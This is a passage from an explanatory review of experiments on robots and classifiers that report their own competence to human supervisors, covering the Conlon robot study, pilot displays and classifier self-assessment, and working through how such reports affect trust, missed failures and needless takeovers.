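Conlon and colleagues had 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, guide a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the areas the robot had visited or could currently sense. Participants had more choices in this study, since they could let the robot drive, take over, or abort the mission at any time.

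Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted the task, and 0.1 for each step they drove manually. They therefore had a reason to let the robot drive when it could manage and to step in when it couldn't.

Everyone did some tasks without reports and some with them. One group got *informed* reports, which the robot calculated by simulating the task. For the other group, the computer picked one of the five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good", at random. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. Some participants had a robot that followed its plan, while others had one that chose a random move half the time.

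Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. The paper gives the size of the effect as a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). That number doesn't match the paper's own test result, a chi-squared value of 19.813 from 904 tasks:

V = √(19.813 / 904) ≈ 0.15

By the usual conventions, 0.15 is a small effect. The same formula gives 0.36 for the difference between the good driver and the erratic one. Improving the robot's driving therefore made much more difference than adding reports, although making half a robot's moves random is a drastic change. The evidence is also a little weaker than the test suggests, because the test treats the tasks as independent. Each person did about eight of them, and a careful person is likely to be careful every time.

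Participants aborted more missions when they had reports, perhaps because they took a low rating as a sign that the task was hard. Some of those aborts would have prevented a fall into a crater and others would have been needless, but the study's outcome measure counts them all the same way. Under the scoring rule, aborting was better than letting the robot drive only if the chance of failure was above 60%.

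Informed reports did not significantly raise self-reported trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). Better driving raised both kinds of trust a great deal. People did change their behavior with the reports, taking over more of the driving when the rating was "bad" or "very bad" and leaving more of it to the robot when the rating was "good" or "very good".

Conlon and colleagues saw that people tended to follow the report even when its ratings were random. Someone who did so would leave the robot alone among the craters after a false "very good" and do work the robot could have done after a false "very bad." The researchers left random reports out of their tests of outcomes and trust, so they did not estimate how many extra failures the wrong reports caused.

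Some of the informed reports may have been wrong too. According to the paper, the robot simulated itself following its plan. If it did this even when half its moves would be random, its reports would have been too optimistic.

The researchers' project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists a second paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), under the same 155-person study, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

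### Physical robots

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports a later experiment with a physical robot. The only supervisor was the paper's first author, who did ten runs with no comparison group. Israelsen and colleagues cite the experiment as a human participant study with similar findings, but it was closer to a demonstration.

In each run, a wheeled robot set off with high confidence, and then someone put a cardboard box in its way. The robot detected that it was no longer moving as predicted, reassessed the task and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. This shows that the reporting system works on real hardware, but not what an ordinary supervisor would do, because this one had helped to design the system. The researchers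 call for full studies with human subjects.

Conlon's project page for *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a live ground robot while doing other tasks. The promised results aren't on the page. The other tasks are important because a supervisor with nothing else to do can watch the robot and may not need its reports.

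People have also used a robot of this kind outside the laboratory. University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes a two-week mission at a research station in the Utah desert, where a six-person crew lived as if they were on Mars. Before each task, their robot reported whether it could reach the site, avoid obstacles and return before its battery ran out. After some early problems, it completed every survey the crew requested. This result is encouraging, but the mission had no comparison crew working without the reports.

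### Pilots and image classifiers

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested confidence reports with trained pilots who used a decision aid while flying in icing conditions. Some pilots saw a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time, while the others knew only how reliable the aid was overall. Taylor (2022) reports in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* that the display led to better-calibrated trust.

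This is a stricter test than comparing reports with no reports, because the pilots who knew the overall reliability already had an accurate number, although it was the same every time.

Updates can also come too fast for people to follow. Taylor's team tested displays for pilots whose aircraft flew itself in a simulated dogfight, including one that showed the aircraft's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The aircraft's software often revised its assessments several times a second, so the team concluded that displays have to change more slowly. It also found that the chance of winning was hard to compute and that the estimate had to be reliable to be useful.

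Two experiments with image classifiers suggest that the quality of the reports also matters. In 2021, Ingram and colleagues showed people a classifier's confidence in its labels and found that this did not increase their trust, which depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the choice of confidence measure explained this result. Ingram and colleagues had used the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong.

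Warmsley and colleagues therefore compared that kind of confidence with a better kind, produced by a separate program trained to recognize when the classifier was right. Sixteen people worked with both versions, which were equally accurate, on 50 pictures each. For every picture, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to step in. The table shows the averages for the first eight participants.

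| | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the classifier got wrong, out of 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong labels that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct labels that the person needlessly replaced | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy of person and classifier together | 90% | 95% |

Better self-assessment halved the missed failures and more than halved the needless takeovers. Trust was 34% higher in this round. In a second round with the other eight people, the classifier used a prediction of each person's trust to decide when to ask for help, and trust was 52% higher.

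These effects are large, but the experiment leaves some doubt about their size in practice. All 16 participants were scientists and engineers at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also work, and the researchers have applied for a patent on the technology. The pictures clearly showed things such as dogs and ships, so the participants, unlike a drone supervisor many miles away, could easily have labeled every one themselves.

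Both versions displayed a confidence score and asked for help, so the experiment compared good reports with poor ones. It can't show whether people with the poorer version would have done better with no reports. It also doesn't prove that poor confidence values caused the null result in 2021, because Warmsley and colleagues both changed the values and added requests for help.

### Trust ratings and decisions

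The effect on trust varied across the studies, from no significant change in the robot study to an increase of half in the second round with the classifier. A bigger increase isn't necessarily better. Israelsen and colleagues see the small increase in the truck study as a sign that people had formed reasonable expectations of a truck that often failed, rather than trusting it more just because it gave reports.

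Average trust can also stay the same while decisions improve. Suppose a supervisor rates their trust in the drone at 60 out of 100 before every mission. With accurate reports, they might rate it at 90 before good missions and 30 before bad ones. If there were equal numbers of each, the average would still be 60, but the supervisor would now know which missions to cancel. So the result from Ingram and colleagues doesn't show that confidence reports are useless for decisions.

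Okamura and Yamada (2020) use a definition of miscalibrated trust that is closer to the decision itself. As Taylor outlines it, the definition compares the machine's actual chance of success, P(auto), with the person's estimate of that chance, P(trust), and the person's own chance of doing the task by hand, P(man):

- Over-trust: P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)
- Under-trust: P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)

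A supervisor's error about a machine's ability counts as over-trust or under-trust only if it changes who does the job. Suppose a supervisor who flies a drone by remote control gets usable photographs 80% of the time, and in today's wind the drone would manage 60% by itself. If the supervisor thinks the drone's chance is 90%, they will wrongly leave it to fly alone. If they think it is 70%, they are still too optimistic, but they will correctly take the controls.

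Okamura and Yamada's system gave people a cue only when it detected one of these two errors. All four kinds of cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue. Similarly, some pilots in Taylor's project asked for an indicator of who had the upper hand to appear only when they were on the defensive.

### False reassurance

Researchers who study warnings use *reliance* to mean carrying on when there is no warning, and *compliance* to mean acting on a warning. Missed failures are dangerous when reliance is high, because the supervisor has stopped looking for failures. Needless refusals mainly reduce compliance.

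The running example shows how much harm false reassurance could do. The drone would fail on 400 of 10,000 missions, and the experts' list covers 300 of those failures. Suppose the supervisor also checks each mission and notices half of the failures that the list doesn't cover. The table shows how many failures both the list and the supervisor would miss, including for a weaker list that covers 160 failures.

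| | Supervisor keeps checking | Supervisor stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 200 | 400 |
| List that covers 300 failures | 50 | 100 |
| List that covers 160 failures | 120 | 240 |

With the better list, a supervisor who stops checking misses twice as many failures as one who continues, but still does better than a careful supervisor without a list. With the weaker list, a supervisor who stops checking does worse than a careful one without a list. A list can therefore do harm if it replaces a check that caught more failures than the list does.

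The best evidence for false reassurance is the robot study, in which people tended to follow even random ratings. Warmsley and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens as evidence that unreliable cues can make calibration worse. But random ratings may be easier to recognize as unreliable than a real list, because they are often obviously wrong. The drone's list is right about 98.9% of the missions it doesn't flag, so a supervisor has about a 58% chance of seeing 50 of these in a row without a failure. After such a run, the supervisor has good reason to believe that a mission without a warning is safe.

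### Ignored warnings

Two out of three warnings from the drone's list are wrong. A supervisor who overrules four warnings has about a one in five chance of seeing all four flights succeed, and may then conclude that the list is too cautious. If they ignored half of its warnings at random, they would fly 300 more successful missions, but missed failures would rise from 100 to 250.

The experiments on confidence reports provide weaker evidence of disuse after false alarms than of false reassurance. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse in automation generally, but none of these experiments tested whether people stop responding to a machine's reports of low confidence after several false alarms. Most would have been too short to test this. In the robot study, for example, each person did only about four tasks with reports.

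Warmsley and colleagues did include a way to reduce unwanted requests. In their first round, the classifier initially asked for help whenever its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by 5 percentage points each time a person ignored a request and rose by 5 each time a person stepped in without being asked. After six ignored requests, the classifier would ask only when its confidence was below 20%.

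This makes sense if the person ignored the requests because the classifier was right. But an overconfident supervisor also ignores warnings, and would get fewer of them under the same rule. It would be safer to lower the threshold only after checking that the ignored warnings had been false.

### Calculated reports and experts' lists

The human studies that Israelsen and colleagues cite in support of reporting all used calculated confidence. Neither those studies nor the experiments with pilots and classifiers compared calculated reports with expert-written limits, so they provide only indirect evidence that expert-written limits help.

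Some of the robot study's results should carry over to expert-written limits. Participants saw only a one-sentence rating. A table of expert-written values could produce the same sentence, and people would have no reason to react differently if it was right equally often.

It might not be right as often, though. In the truck study, the same model produced the confidence reports and described the roads and the gang in the game, so the reports couldn't miss a hazard like salt on a lens. Real calculations and real lists both miss hazards, probably different ones. The experiments therefore show that fairly accurate reports help, but not which method produces more accurate reports for a real machine.

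An expert's list can also give a reason with each warning, whereas the reports in the truck and robot studies were mostly ratings without reasons. McGinley and Ahmed planned a study in which people supervising a lunar rover could check the reasons for its rating, such as several obstacles it would have trouble avoiding. They expected this to improve people's scores and to limit the loss of trust when the rover failed after reporting low confidence.

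When nothing is wrong, a plain list gives no message, but a calculated report may show "very good confidence". That reassurance might make people less watchful than silence would, or it might make no difference.

A direct test would give supervisors the same missions with an expert's list, a calculated report, both or neither. The missions should include hazards that neither the experts nor the people who built the model knew about, and failures should be about as rare as they are in real work. The researchers should count missed failures and needless refusals separately, and run the test long enough to see whether supervisors stop checking or start ignoring warnings. At a 4% failure rate, a supervisor would need about 250 missions to encounter ten that would fail, at least six times as many decisions as anyone made in the truck study.
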